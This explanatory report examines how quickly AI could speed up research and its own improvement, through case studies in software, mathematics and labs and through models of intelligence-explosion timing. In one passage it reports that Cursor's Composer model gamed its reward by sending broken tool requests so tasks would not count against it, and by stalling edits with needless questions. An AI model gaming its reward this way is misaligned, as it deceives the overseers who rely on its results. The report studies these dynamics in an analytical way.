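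Practising AI research is slower, because testing a new training method requires training a system with it. That might take minutes for a very small system and months for a large one, and a method that helps small systems may not help large ones. An AI could practise on small systems and become very good at improving them within days, but its developers would still need to train some large systems to see whether the skill carried over.

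AlphaGo's history also suggests that better ideas could shorten large training runs. The version that beat Lee took several months to train, and faster thinking alone wouldn't have sped up its computers. But AlphaGo Zero's method produced a much stronger player in three days. A team that had thought of it in 2015 might have skipped the slower version, provided it had enough chips. The 15 months from professional to superhuman Go are therefore a poor guide to the minimum time. Still, to do it in three days, the team would have had to work about 150 times faster and fit in all the failed designs and test runs.

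A training run that took days would help experimental science much less, because laboratories would still limit how fast new results arrived. AlphaGo Zero therefore makes it credible that machines can quickly become superhuman at skills a computer can score by itself, but it gives little reason to expect the same speed across research as a whole.

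## Which research tasks do AI systems already finish in hours or days?

By late 2026, AI systems had finished some projects in hours or days that would probably have taken people months or years. The clearest cases come from software and mathematics, where a computer can check much of the result. Many of the times and comparisons come from the people or companies that did the work, and the table marks these as self-reported.

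| Case | Time taken | Human comparison | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translating the program Bun into another language | 11 days (self-reported) | Three engineers for about a year (self-reported) | The new version runs inside a widely used product |
| Two of Paul Erdős's problems | 15 and 16 hours | Open for decades | A computer checked both proofs |
| A case of the Navier–Stokes problem | 88 hours, plus 17 for checking (self-reported) | Problem open for nearly 90 years | The computer-checked proof differs from the published paper |
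| 372 groups of mathematical results | Computing worth about 3 hours each (self-reported) | Open problems of various ages | About 42 percent have computer-checkable proofs |
| 41 supposedly new materials | 17 days | 50 to 100 times fewer samples per day (self-reported) | Critics found no new materials |

### Rewriting Bun

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript code outside a web browser. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, originally wrote it in Zig, a language in which programmers have to release memory themselves. Mistakes with memory caused many of Bun's crashes. Another language, Rust, catches many such mistakes before the program can run.

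In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes using AI to translate all 535,496 lines of Bun's code in May 2026. Up to 64 copies of Anthropic's Claude worked at the same time. For each change, one copy wrote the code and at least two others looked for faults in it. The new version passed all of Bun's tests after 11 days, at a cost of about $165,000 at Anthropic's normal prices.

Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the program well would have needed about a year, which would mean AI did the rewrite about 33 times faster. Nobody has tested that estimate, and Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025. He also says the team would never have done the rewrite without AI, because it couldn't have fixed bugs or added features during that year.

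Writing the code took only a small part of the 11 days. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* reports that the translation took about two days, followed by about 12 hours of fixing errors that stopped the code from compiling. Getting the program to pass its tests took most of the remaining time. At first 972 test files failed, and two days later 23 still did. Some tests took more than a minute, and the computer running them ran out of disk space and crashed several times.

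The project suited AI unusually well. The old program showed exactly what the new one should do, and the tests made more than a million separate checks. The tests were written in a third language, so they worked on both versions. Bun's developers had already spent five years working out what the program should do and how to tell whether it worked, which someone writing a new kind of program would have to do first.

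Although the new version passed the tests, Sumner lists 19 faults that the rewrite introduced, all since fixed. Several came from lines that look almost the same in Zig and Rust but behave differently. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, started using the new version on 17 June, 45 days after the translation began. Willison (2026), a software developer, found the names of 563 Rust files inside his copy of Claude Code. This confirms that people are using the rewrite, but doesn't show how long people would have needed to write it. On 8 July, Bun's other users could still get the new version only as a preview.

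### The Erdős problems

Fast results in mathematics show how quickly research can go when a computer both produces an idea and tests it, although Kelly's argument about experiments doesn't apply to mathematics.

Paul Erdős, who died in 1996, posed many hundreds of mathematical problems. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician who catalogues them, chose 68 that were still unsolved in August 2026 and that he considered difficult and important. Epoch AI gave five AI models one attempt at each problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. The models had to write their proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

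Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems. It disproved one conjecture in 15 hours for $218 and proved another in 16 hours for $247. The other four models solved none.

These figures leave out the cost of failed attempts. In further attempts with larger budgets, Astra solved three more problems. A successful attempt cost between $47 and $1,384, but all the attempts together cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 for each of the five problems solved. Failed attempts needn't add to calendar time, because they can run in parallel. But nobody could have picked a particular problem from the list and expected an answer the next day.

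There is also no good human baseline in hours, because nobody recorded how long mathematicians had spent on these problems. A problem that has been open for 40 years might have had 40 years of serious attention or a few afternoons. Bloom chose problems that seemed hard, which makes a few afternoons less likely.

The trial may also understate what Astra can do, because writing a proof in Lean can be much harder than writing it for people. When an OpenAI model settled another Erdős problem, the ordinary proof was 18 pages long. The Lean version had 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to include a proof of an earlier result that the paper could cite. Astra might have found ideas for other proofs but run out of money before formalising them.

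By 29 October, the number of problems solved by anyone had risen to 17 of the 68, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of these solutions were in a large release of proofs from OpenAI.

### What happened to OpenAI's 722 manuscripts?

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced a broad set of new results from an unreleased model. The results came in 722 manuscripts, which OpenAI sorted into 372 groups of related results. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI claimed to have fully solved 63 percent of the 372 problems and solved special cases of another 27 percent.

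International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems. The average result used as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, a paid OpenAI service, though the calendar time may have been longer or shorter. If each failure used as much computing as each success, the computing used per group of results was closer to 32 hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, has asked OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve, which would greatly improve such estimates.

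Checking the manuscripts has taken much longer than producing them. About 42 percent of the main results came with complete Lean proofs. A computer can check these proofs quickly, but only a person who understands the problem can confirm that the Lean version states it correctly. Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had confirmed this for the new results. By then, OpenAI had withdrawn three manuscripts because of a sign error and repaired 14 others.

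The share with Lean proofs was still about 42 percent in late November, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Sutherland expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thought some proofs would contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worried mainly about the proofs that no computer had checked.

Many of the manuscripts are also hard to read. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician says a senior colleague tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. If an expert needed a week to check each manuscript, one expert would need almost 14 years to check all 722. A hundred experts could do it in about seven weeks, if that many had the right knowledge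 and were available.

### Navier–Stokes and later results

A month earlier, OpenAI had published its most famous result, on the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for the motion of fluids always have well-behaved solutions. It is one of seven problems for which a mathematical institute offers a million dollars each. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that, by OpenAI's figures, finding a solution took about 88 hours and formalising and verifying it took 17 hours, less than four and a half days in total.

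Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, two mathematicians who had been working on the problem, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denies this. If the allegation is true, the 88 hours leave out some of the time people spent finding the approach.

Four weeks after OpenAI published the solution, mathematicians were still working out what the model had proved. *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, in the Hindustan Times, reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof doesn't match the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code probably solves the problem and that the paper contains something different. OpenAI says its models may have produced two separate proofs.

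On 26 October OpenAI announced three more major results. One would disprove the exponential time hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how quickly certain hard puzzles can be solved. Inc. Russia reports that three specialists will check this result, two of whom helped formulate the hypothesis in 1999. Another result concerns a theory in particle physics. OpenAI gave the 1,147-page proof to a committee of five physicists, who want to be convinced that it is correct before they release it.

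Even in mathematics, where the whole test can run on a computer, a result may take days to produce and months to understand and accept. The delay matters less to an AI that only needs a correct theorem for its next proof. If the theorem is stated correctly and Lean accepts its proof, the AI can continue without waiting for anyone to read the paper.

### Biology and automated laboratories

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system, according to Reuters. The New York Times then reported that a research group in Copenhagen said it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. If so, much of the slow work was done before Claude started.

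Claude's contribution may still have been important, since someone can study an enzyme for years and miss what it does, as Fermi's group missed fission. But measuring how much time Claude saved would require knowing how long the enzyme researchers would have taken to reach the same conclusion without it.

Automated laboratories speed up the experiments themselves. The A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California makes solid materials in a loop:

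1. A program chooses a material that calculations predict should be stable, and proposes a recipe based on published ones.
2. Robots mix the powders and heat them in a furnace.
3. An X-ray instrument measures the product, and a program compares the pattern with the one it expects.
4. If there is too little of the target material, the program changes the recipe and tries again.

*An Autonomous Laboratory for the Accelerated Synthesis of Novel Materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) reported that an autonomous laboratory made 41 new compounds in 17 days, out of 58 it tried to make. The laboratory's operators say it can process 50 to 100 times as many samples a day as a person.

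Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) disputed the claim in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, concluding that the A-Lab hadn't discovered any new materials. The calculations had treated each kind of atom as having its own fixed position in the crystal, but in many real crystals, atoms of similar metals share positions at random. Leeman and colleagues argued that about two thirds of the supposedly new compounds were probably known materials with this kind of disorder. Ordered and disordered versions of a compound can produce very similar X-ray patterns, which the program couldn't reliably tell apart.

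The A-Lab's robots performed the syntheses in 17 days, which is good evidence that machines can speed up laboratory work. Its results don't reliably show that machines can discover a new material every ten hours, because that claim depended on an analysis that experts rejected.

Automated experiments are easier to trust when an instrument can directly measure the result researchers want. A mobile robot at the University of Liverpool ran the 688 chemistry experiments in eight days mentioned earlier. It was looking for mixtures that use light to produce hydrogen from water, and it could measure the hydrogen directly. The best mixture it found was six times as active as the ones it started with, though producing hydrogen in a factory would still take much more work.

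### Why do large speed-ups on tasks produce small ones overall?

Anthropic asks its models to speed up a program that trains a small language model. In 2026, one model made the program run about 52 times faster. Anthropic estimates that a skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it run four times faster. But the company found no sustained doubling in the overall pace of its research.

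The two figures measure different things. The first measures how much faster the program ran, which doesn't show how much sooner a researcher would finish a project. Even if AI made some research tasks 52 times faster, those tasks would have to make up about 51 percent of the original time for the whole project to go twice as fast.

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, cite Anthropic's own figures that AI wrote over 80 percent of its approved code in May 2026 and did 26 percent of its research and development work in August with only high-level supervision. If that 26 percent once took 26 percent of the staff's time and now takes none, the work would go only 1.35 times faster, because the other 74 percent would remain. The real gain may be larger, since AI also speeds up parts of the remaining work, but someone still has to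 choose experiments and wait for the results. Chan and colleagues note that training runs can take three months or more.

AI may also be best at the tasks that companies use to test it. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) warn in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that systems could improve more on narrow tests of AI research than on other valuable work. Making one program run faster is an ideal test because the AI can time every attempt and immediately keep what works. Chan and colleagues point out that GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks, taken from OpenAI's research, that experienced people can complete in hours or days.

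Software developers show a similar gap. Demirer, Musolff and Yang reported in September 2026 that AI tools increased coding activity by up to 180 percent, but software releases rose by only 30 percent, and downloads didn't rise to match.

If coding had become 2.8 times faster and nothing else had changed, a 30 percent rise in releases would mean that coding used to take about 36 percent of the time needed for a release. This estimate is rough because it treats coding activity as speed and uses the highest figure, a 180 percent increase. The rest of the time could go to deciding what to build, reviewing other developers' changes, testing the program and preparing it for users. Some of the extra code may also be less useful. Downloads depend on whether people want another program, and faster coding doesn't give them more time to try it.

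The hard part of research may be deciding what would answer the question. Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026) gave questions from two unpublished AI research papers to agents based on Claude Opus 4.8. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected the results in both cases. A run with another company's model on one of the papers gave similar results. Two cases are very few, and authors may prefer answers that resemble their own, but they also knew the questions best.

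The agents' speed is therefore hard to compare with a person's. If an agent finishes the engineering in a day and a researcher then spends two months repairing the study, the project has taken two months. If the researcher has to start again, the agent may have saved no time.

Some of these delays could shrink as AI improves. AI reviewers already helped Sumner check more than a million lines of new code in days, and Lean lets a computer check a proof that would take people months to read. Both checks worked because people had already stated what a correct result would look like. AI could help write such statements for other fields, but most experimental research still needs physical tests for an important part of the answer.

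## How short can the cycle of AI improving AI become?

A better AI system can help design its successor, which can then help design the next one. Each cycle has four stages. Human or AI researchers design a change to the system, test it on small models, train a full-sized model that includes it, and deploy that model to work on the next design.

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord calls the calendar time for one cycle of AI improving AI the generation time. He took the term from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions, and thinks most models of AI progress neglect it. If a generation takes three months, an AI can't complete even one cycle in a takeoff that lasts a week.

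### Why the usual equation reaches infinity

Many mathematical models of the loop use an equation of this form:

growth per year = k × A<sup>exponent</sup>

A measures the AI's capability, and k sets the overall speed. The exponent determines how much faster A grows as A gets larger. As with Shulman's emulated researchers, the time per doubling can stay constant, grow or shrink. Here it shrinks if the exponent is above 1.

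Suppose the exponent is 2, k is 1 and A starts at 1. The first doubling takes six months, the second three months and the third six weeks. Each takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into a year, and A reaches infinity at the end of it. A takes 361 days to reach 100 and grows from 100 to infinity in the last four days. A takeoff measured from 100 would therefore happen within days, although it takes a year from the starting level.

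Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real AI to reach infinity. An equation that goes to infinity can still describe part of the growth, well before some limit takes over. He objects to its assumption that every improvement feeds back into research immediately.

Real feedback happens in steps because each cycle takes time. Ord's example is a microphone 30 metres from a loudspeaker. Sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel back to the microphone, so the volume rises in steps of that length. These steps are short enough that an equation that treats the growth as continuous works well, but in AI research a step can last months.

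If the AI in the example can improve itself only at the end of each three-month cycle, A reaches just 3.65 after one year. It reaches about 3,200 after two years and about 10<sup>47</sup> after three. A never becomes infinite, because only a finite number of cycles fit before any date and each adds a finite amount, but it soon becomes very large. Cycles of fixed length therefore delay explosive growth but don't rule it out.

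### Ord's theorem

For A to become infinite by some date, infinitely many cycles have to fit before that date, so the cycles must keep getting shorter. Ord's theorem states exactly what this requires. If T<sub>n</sub> is the length of the nth cycle and G<sub>n</sub> is how much A gains in it, A reaches infinity in a finite time if and only if:

- T<sub>1</sub> + T<sub>2</sub> + T<sub>3</sub> + … adds up to a finite number, and
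- G<sub>1</sub> + G<sub>2</sub> + G<sub>3</sub> + … grows beyond every limit.

Ord calls the first the Zeno condition, because it lets infinitely many steps happen in a finite time, and the second the boundlessness condition. Doing extremely well on one can't make up for failing the other. If the nth cycle takes 1/n years, the total time is infinite, so progress can't become infinite in a finite time, however large the gains per cycle. If it takes 1/n<sup>1.01</sup> years, the total time is finite, and even gains that shrink as 1/n are enough for infinite progress.

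Ord credits the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff with an example from 1985. Suppose AIs take two years of research to double the speed of computers. They then run on the faster computers, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that six months. If nothing limited the speed of computers, infinitely many doublings would fit into four years.

Whether a takeoff could happen within days depends more on the length of the early cycles than on whether A could become infinite. Each case in the table starts with a 90-day cycle.

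| How the cycles change | Time before a cycle takes less than a day | Do the lengths have a finite sum? |
|---|---|---|
| Each takes half as long as the last | 179 days | Yes, 180 days |
| The nth takes 90/n days | 457 days | No |
| Each is 10 percent shorter than the last | 890 days | Yes, 900 days |
| All take 90 days | Never | No |

The cycle falls below a day sooner in the second case than in the third, even though only the third meets the Zeno condition. The theorem is therefore little help in predicting how soon progress becomes very fast.

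In the first case, the opening cycle takes half of the total time, so it could last at most three and a half days if the whole sequence were to fit into a week. If each cycle were only 10 percent shorter than the last, the opening cycle could last no more than 17 hours. A takeoff within days is therefore possible only if the cycle is already short at the start.

So far, the measured reductions in training time are small. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) mentions AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind agent that found algorithms which cut the training time of a language model by 1 percent. That saves about 22 hours on a 90-day run. If cycles started at 90 days and each shortened the next by only 1 percent, they would take more than 24 years to get below a day. This calculation gives some idea of how far AI would have to go beyond this example, but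 it isn't a forecast, since a capable AI might find dozens of such savings in one cycle.

### What happens when the cycles stop getting shorter?

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. If they have a minimum, he finds it plausible that an intelligence explosion would go through four phases:

1. People do the research, and A doubles at a steady pace.
2. AI does more and more of the work. The cycles get shorter, so A grows at an increasing rate.
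3. The cycles reach their minimum length. If each one still multiplies A by the same factor, A again doubles at a steady pace, but a much faster one.
4. A approaches a ceiling, and growth slows down.

The hardware, the training data or the type of algorithm could stop an AI from improving well before it reaches the highest possible intelligence.

If each cycle improves A by 20 percent, for example, A doubles in 342 days with 90-day cycles and in 38 days with 10-day cycles. At the faster rate, it would grow almost 800-fold in a year. Ord also warns that progress could be dangerously fast even if the shape of the curve doesn't change. If AI made everything ten times faster, each year would bring a decade of progress.

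Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, are more optimistic about how far the cycles could shrink. They study a software intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up its own progress by improving AI software while the stock of chips stays the same. In one of their examples, better algorithms make a two-month training run 30 times more efficient. The developers could use a factor of three to shorten the run to 20 days and the remaining factor of ten to train a better system. Eth and Davidson write that if developers can keep doing this, the length of training runs could eventually approach zero.

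Ord is probably right that they would hit a minimum first. Training adjusts a network many times, and each adjustment starts from the result of the last. If a run needs a million adjustments and each takes at least a tenth of a second, the run takes at least about 28 hours. But with 28-hour cycles and gains of 20 percent per cycle, A would double in less than five days, so a minimum of this size would hardly matter for a takeoff within weeks. The bigger obstacle is the time needed to shorten today's cycles that much.

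### How much would retraining slow things down?

Tom Davidson of Forethought tried to estimate how short the cycle can become, using two methods, in *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which he calls a rough research note. He assumes that AI can already do all AI research without people.

The first method counts how many times software must double in efficiency before the pace of progress doubles. Ignoring retraining, Davidson estimates about five. The number depends on how quickly good ideas become harder to find, and he thinks it could be as low as two or higher than ten.

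With retraining, each cycle has two steps, improving the software and training a new model. To make the whole cycle twice as fast, the AI has to halve the time each step takes. It can halve the training time by using one doubling of software efficiency to train an equally capable model with half the computing. That doubling doesn't make the AI any smarter, so the pace of progress doubles after six doublings of efficiency instead of five, and acceleration takes about 20 percent longer. Retraining matters more if progress would otherwise accelerate very quickly. For example, if one doubling of efficiency would have been enough to double the pace, retraining raises that to two.

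The second method uses two spreadsheet models. Both start with an AI that took 100 days to train and with software improving about ten times as fast as in 2025. If effort stayed at its initial level, software would take 35 days to double.

In the model without retraining, the AI uses all the computing power to look for better algorithms, and each one it finds immediately makes it more productive. In the other model, half the computing power goes to continually training the AI. Better algorithms make each new day of training more effective, but at first the new training adds little to the 100 days of training the AI already has. After 60 days, a day of training is four times as effective as at the start, yet the AI's total effective training has grown by only about 60 percent.

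Software reaches infinity after about 5 months without retraining and about 16 months with it. Davidson uses infinity only to mark the end of the model, and expects a real explosion to reach some other limit sooner. He also tried other assumptions:

| Software doublings before the pace doubles | Without retraining | With retraining, first run 100 days | With retraining, first run 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
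| 4.3 | 8 months | 27 months | 16 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 16 months | 10 months |
| 2 | 3 months | 10 months | Not given |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 4.6 months | 3.2 months |

The rows also differ in how fast software improves at the start. In the last row, software would take only half a month to double at the initial level of effort.

Davidson concludes that a software intelligence explosion is unlikely to finish in less than 10 months unless training runs have already become much shorter by the time AI takes over the research, or AI gains a great deal from improvements that don't require retraining. If runs already take a month or less, he considers an explosion of under 10 months much more plausible.

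The two methods give different delays, 20 percent and threefold, because they assume different histories. Counting doublings assumes that developers shorten training runs gradually as progress accelerates. The spreadsheet assumes that AI takes over the research while runs still last 100 days. The more suddenly AI becomes able to do all AI research, the more retraining slows the progress that follows. This weakens the case for expecting a sudden breakthrough to lead to a takeoff within days, because developers would have had no time to shorten the cycle.

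The results are rough estimates. In the retraining model, the AI benefits from new training continuously, whereas a company that had to train each new model from scratch would wait longer. On the other hand, this model leaves out improvements that need no retraining. The note is also inconsistent about the AI's total effective training after 200 days, which is 100 times the starting value in the text but 13 times in a table. Still, even the fastest scenario, which involves no retraining, takes well over a month.

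### How long do training runs take now?

Epoch AI lists training times of 15 days for GPT-3 in 2020, 95 for GPT-4, 100 for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, 89 for Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model and 90 for xAI's Grok 3 in February 2025. Training runs have become longer since GPT-3, whereas a fast takeoff needs them to become shorter. In another analysis, from July 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the training time of the largest language models had grown by about 40 percent a year since 2020. Chan and colleagues take their figure of three months or more for training runs from this analysis, so the figure doesn't reflect any changes after July 2025.

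Epoch AI expects training runs to stop getting longer at about nine months, probably around 2027. A developer that starts a very long run commits to the algorithms and chips available at the time, so a competitor that starts later with better ones can overtake it.

How long a training run can be before it is better to wait and start later depends on how fast technology is improving. Epoch AI estimates that each year algorithms become 3 times as efficient and chips deliver 1.35 times as much computing for the same money, which together make training about 4 times as cost-effective. If a developer wants the best possible model by a given date, and the run can use only the chips and algorithms available when it starts, the best length is the time it takes for training to become about 2.7 times as cost-effective. At Epoch AI's rates that is 8.6 months, which matches its central estimate.

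The same rule suggests that if algorithms improved ten times as fast, the best length for a training run would fall to about 32 days, close to the shorter runs in Davidson's table. Developers would have a strong reason to shorten their runs as AI took over more of the research, which supports his more optimistic method. But one-day runs would be best only if training became 2.7 times as efficient every day. Progress would already be extremely fast by then, so this kind of competition wouldn't produce one-day runs early enough to start a takeoff.

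### Do frequent releases mean short generations?

AI companies release models much more often than they used to. In *The Release Clock*, Segreto counts the main models from seven companies. The average gap between one release and the next, from any of the seven, fell from 38 days in 2023 to 29 in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 8 in the first half of 2026. The seven companies released 23 models in that half-year, so an average company released one about every eight weeks.

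That roughly fits the release dates of Anthropic's Claude Opus models. According to prosperinai's *AI Releases Are Accelerating...Even More?*, version 4.6 came out in February 2026, 4.7 in April and 4.8 in May.

Tunguz, an investor, used data from the testing company Artificial Analysis and found no upward trend in the rate of releases after November 2025. Large improvements in the best available score came about three and a half months apart. Segreto and Tunguz may both be right, since releases could have become more frequent during 2025 and then levelled off. The time between large improvements is probably a better guide to progress than the rate of releases, because a company can release a new version whenever it likes, even if it is only slightly better.

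Neither figure is a generation time. A car factory can finish a car every minute even if each car takes a day to build. Similarly, a company that starts a new model every month and spends six months designing and training each one could release a model every month, but the feedback loop would still take at least six months. The interval between releases can also overstate the length of the loop, since a company can use a model for its own research months before releasing it.

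Ord suggests that governments could require AI companies to report their generation times, especially for the two main phases of training. Pretraining, in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text, takes up most of a long training run. Post-training then teaches the model particular skills and behaviour. With separate figures, governments could tell whether companies are shortening the slow phase or repeating the fast one more often.

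### Improvement without a new training run

Developers can improve an AI without repeating its pretraining. Three methods could give a much shorter loop:

- *Post-training an existing model.* This usually takes much less time than pretraining, although companies have been spending more on it.
- *Better software around the model.* Developers can give a fixed model better tools, instructions or ways of keeping notes.
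- *Cheaper operation.* One technique stores the model's numbers less precisely, so it needs less memory and computing. The same chips can then run more copies or run each copy faster.

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, already updates models within hours. In 2026 it described how it trains its programming model, Composer, using rewards based on what users do with the model's work. It releases a new version every five hours. For another model, which suggests edits as people type, Cursor needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect data for the next training step.

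The gains were modest. According to daily.dev's summary of the Composer results, users kept the model's edits 2.28 percent more often and sent 3.13 percent fewer dissatisfied replies, and the model responded 10.3 percent faster. The model also learned to cheat, a mistake that a fast loop can repeat many times before anyone notices. It sometimes made broken requests to its tools so that a task wouldn't count against it, or asked unnecessary questions to delay an edit.

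Composer's cycle is also short because it leaves out most of AI research. People designed the training method, and the model doesn't redesign it in each five-hour cycle. The cycle also needs reactions from people, who take time to read code and decide whether to keep it. So Cursor has shown that a company can train and deploy a model within hours, but not that an AI can design a better successor that quickly.

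Longer post-training can achieve more. Cursor built Composer 2.5, released in May 2026, on the same pretrained model as Composer 2, but with more training and harder practice tasks. Cursor describes the new model as substantially better. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports outside tests in which Composer 2.5 beat Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 when those two models ran at lower reasoning settings. Cursor therefore got much closer to the best models without new pretraining, although these tests covered only programming.

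Changing the software around a model can be quicker still, as when GPT-6 Astra scored much higher on ARC-AGI-3 with a different harness. Eth and Davidson cite an analysis in which single improvements to post-training or to the surrounding software often helped as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would, and occasionally as much as a hundredfold increase, though only in particular areas. They also report that the cost of running a language model of a given ability had halved about every 3.6 months since late 2021, partly because of cheaper hardware and lower profit margins.

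This is why Davidson thinks such methods could allow a very fast takeoff. If they provide most of the improvement, his model without retraining applies, and 16 months become 5. Different kinds of improvement can also multiply. If better tools make an AI twice as productive and more efficient operation doubles the number of copies, the same chips could do up to four times as much work.

Ord expects the fastest loops to run out of improvements early. He estimates that a cycle takes decades for a new generation of chip-making machines, months for better pretraining, and seconds for changes to the software around a model. But the quickest loops change only a small part of what makes an AI good at research. An AI could repeatedly redesign its own tools and instructions, and the first few versions might be much better. Ord thinks it very unlikely, however, that the improvements would continue indefinitely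 if the underlying model stayed the same.

Suppose an AI redesigns its tools once a day, and the first redesign makes it 20 percent more productive. If every later redesign also adds 20 percent, the AI will be about 240 times as productive after 30 days. If each gain is instead half the size of the previous one, it will never be more than 46 percent more productive than at the start. The second case fails Ord's boundlessness condition, and shorter cycles would only bring the AI to the same limit sooner.

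We don't yet know which case is closer to the truth. Chan and colleagues find no direct evidence on how much slow processes such as training runs would hold back progress, and say it is unclear how much workarounds can help. The Composer and ARC-AGI-3 results don't settle the question either, because each compares only a few versions and people designed the changes.

The fast and slow loops could also work together. Each new pretrained model might allow another round of quick improvements to its tools and post-training, so progress would come in bursts of a few days, separated by months of training. One burst could produce a takeoff only if improving the tools and post-training of a single pretrained model were enough to take AI from human level to far beyond it. AI companies could test this by keeping the pretrained model fixed, letting it redesign its own tools and post-training dozens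 of times, and publishing how much each round improved its performance.

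## Would AI research accelerate enough to compress years into days?

Research would have to go 52 times as fast as it does today to fit a year of AI progress into a week, and 365 times as fast to fit it into a day. Short research cycles would allow such speeds but wouldn't guarantee them. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, progress could slow even if AI researchers worked without a break.

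Economists describe the balance between research effort and difficulty with one number, the returns to research effort, or r. This is how many times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. Cumulative effort includes all the work done so far, so each doubling takes twice as much work as the one before.

Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers. If extra researchers don't duplicate one another's work, then:

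- At r = 2, a doubling of effort makes software four times as efficient. Four times as many researchers then do twice as much work, so the next doubling takes half as long.
- At r = 1, twice as many researchers do twice as much work, and the next doubling takes just as long.
- At r = 0.5, only 1.4 times as many researchers do twice as much work, so the next doubling takes 1.4 times as long.

Progress therefore speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. Chan and colleagues point out that r must eventually fall below 1, because software can't improve forever.

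### How large is r?

Researchers estimate r by comparing how fast algorithms have improved with how fast the research workforce has grown. Chan and colleagues use estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, whose central values for three areas of AI research run from 1.2 to 1.9. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, compares two of these with other estimates, including one for computer chess by Ege Erdil and colleagues and one by Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*

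| Estimate | Field | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision, with adjustments | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |

Only the range for language models lies entirely above 1. The range for Ho and Whitfill's third area, 0.38 to 2.71, doesn't.

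Davidson and Houlden's figure shows how much these estimates depend on judgement. They start from 1.4 for computer vision and double it, because better training produces more capable AI as well as more copies. They raise the result to 4 to include post-training, then lower it to 3 because the number of chips for experiments would stop growing. They cut it to 1.7 because researchers could no longer pick the easy improvements that come with each larger generation of hardware. Finally, they reduce it to 1.2 because they expect returns to worsen by 2030. Without the doubling, the result would be about 0.6.

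The historical data also make it hard to separate the effects of better ideas and more chips, since the two grew together. Chan and colleagues give the example of the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, which helps large models much more than small ones. Estimates of r may therefore be too high for a world with a fixed number of chips. But most estimates leave out improvements in post-training and tools, and including them would raise r.

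### When would a year's progress take a week?

Chan and colleagues average Ho and Whitfill's estimates to project what would happen after full automation. In their projection, the first doubling of software efficiency takes 4.5 months, as it does today, and each later one takes 76 percent as long as the one before. After about 17 months, research goes ten times as fast as today, so a year's worth of today's progress takes about five weeks.

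If the same formula continued to hold, research would reach 52 times today's pace less than two months later, and 365 times about ten days after that. By then software would be almost four million times as efficient as at the start. So this model leads to years of progress in days if r stays the same for about 22 doublings.

But the projection also depends on how much adding researchers speeds up progress. Chan and colleagues use an average in which doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. Other models usually assume that it at most doubles the pace, because researchers duplicate one another's work. Davidson and Houlden's central assumption is that it makes progress only 1.23 times as fast, partly because the researchers would have to share the same chips. With that figure and the same r, reaching ten times today's pace would take about six years instead of 17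 months.

The projection is also cautious because it assumes that progress starts at today's pace. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone has enough computing power to run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers, if running expert-level AI takes no more computing power than running today's systems. The leading companies employ thousands of researchers. If so many AI researchers began work at the same time, progress might speed up immediately.

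### Forethought's forecast

Davidson and Houlden imagine replacing each researcher at an AI company with 30 equally capable AIs, each thinking 30 times as fast, which increases the amount of thinking 900-fold. They guess that this would make software progress 2 to 32 times as fast, with a median of 8. Part of their evidence is a survey of five AI researchers, who estimated that AI progress as a whole would be 2 to 20 times as fast.

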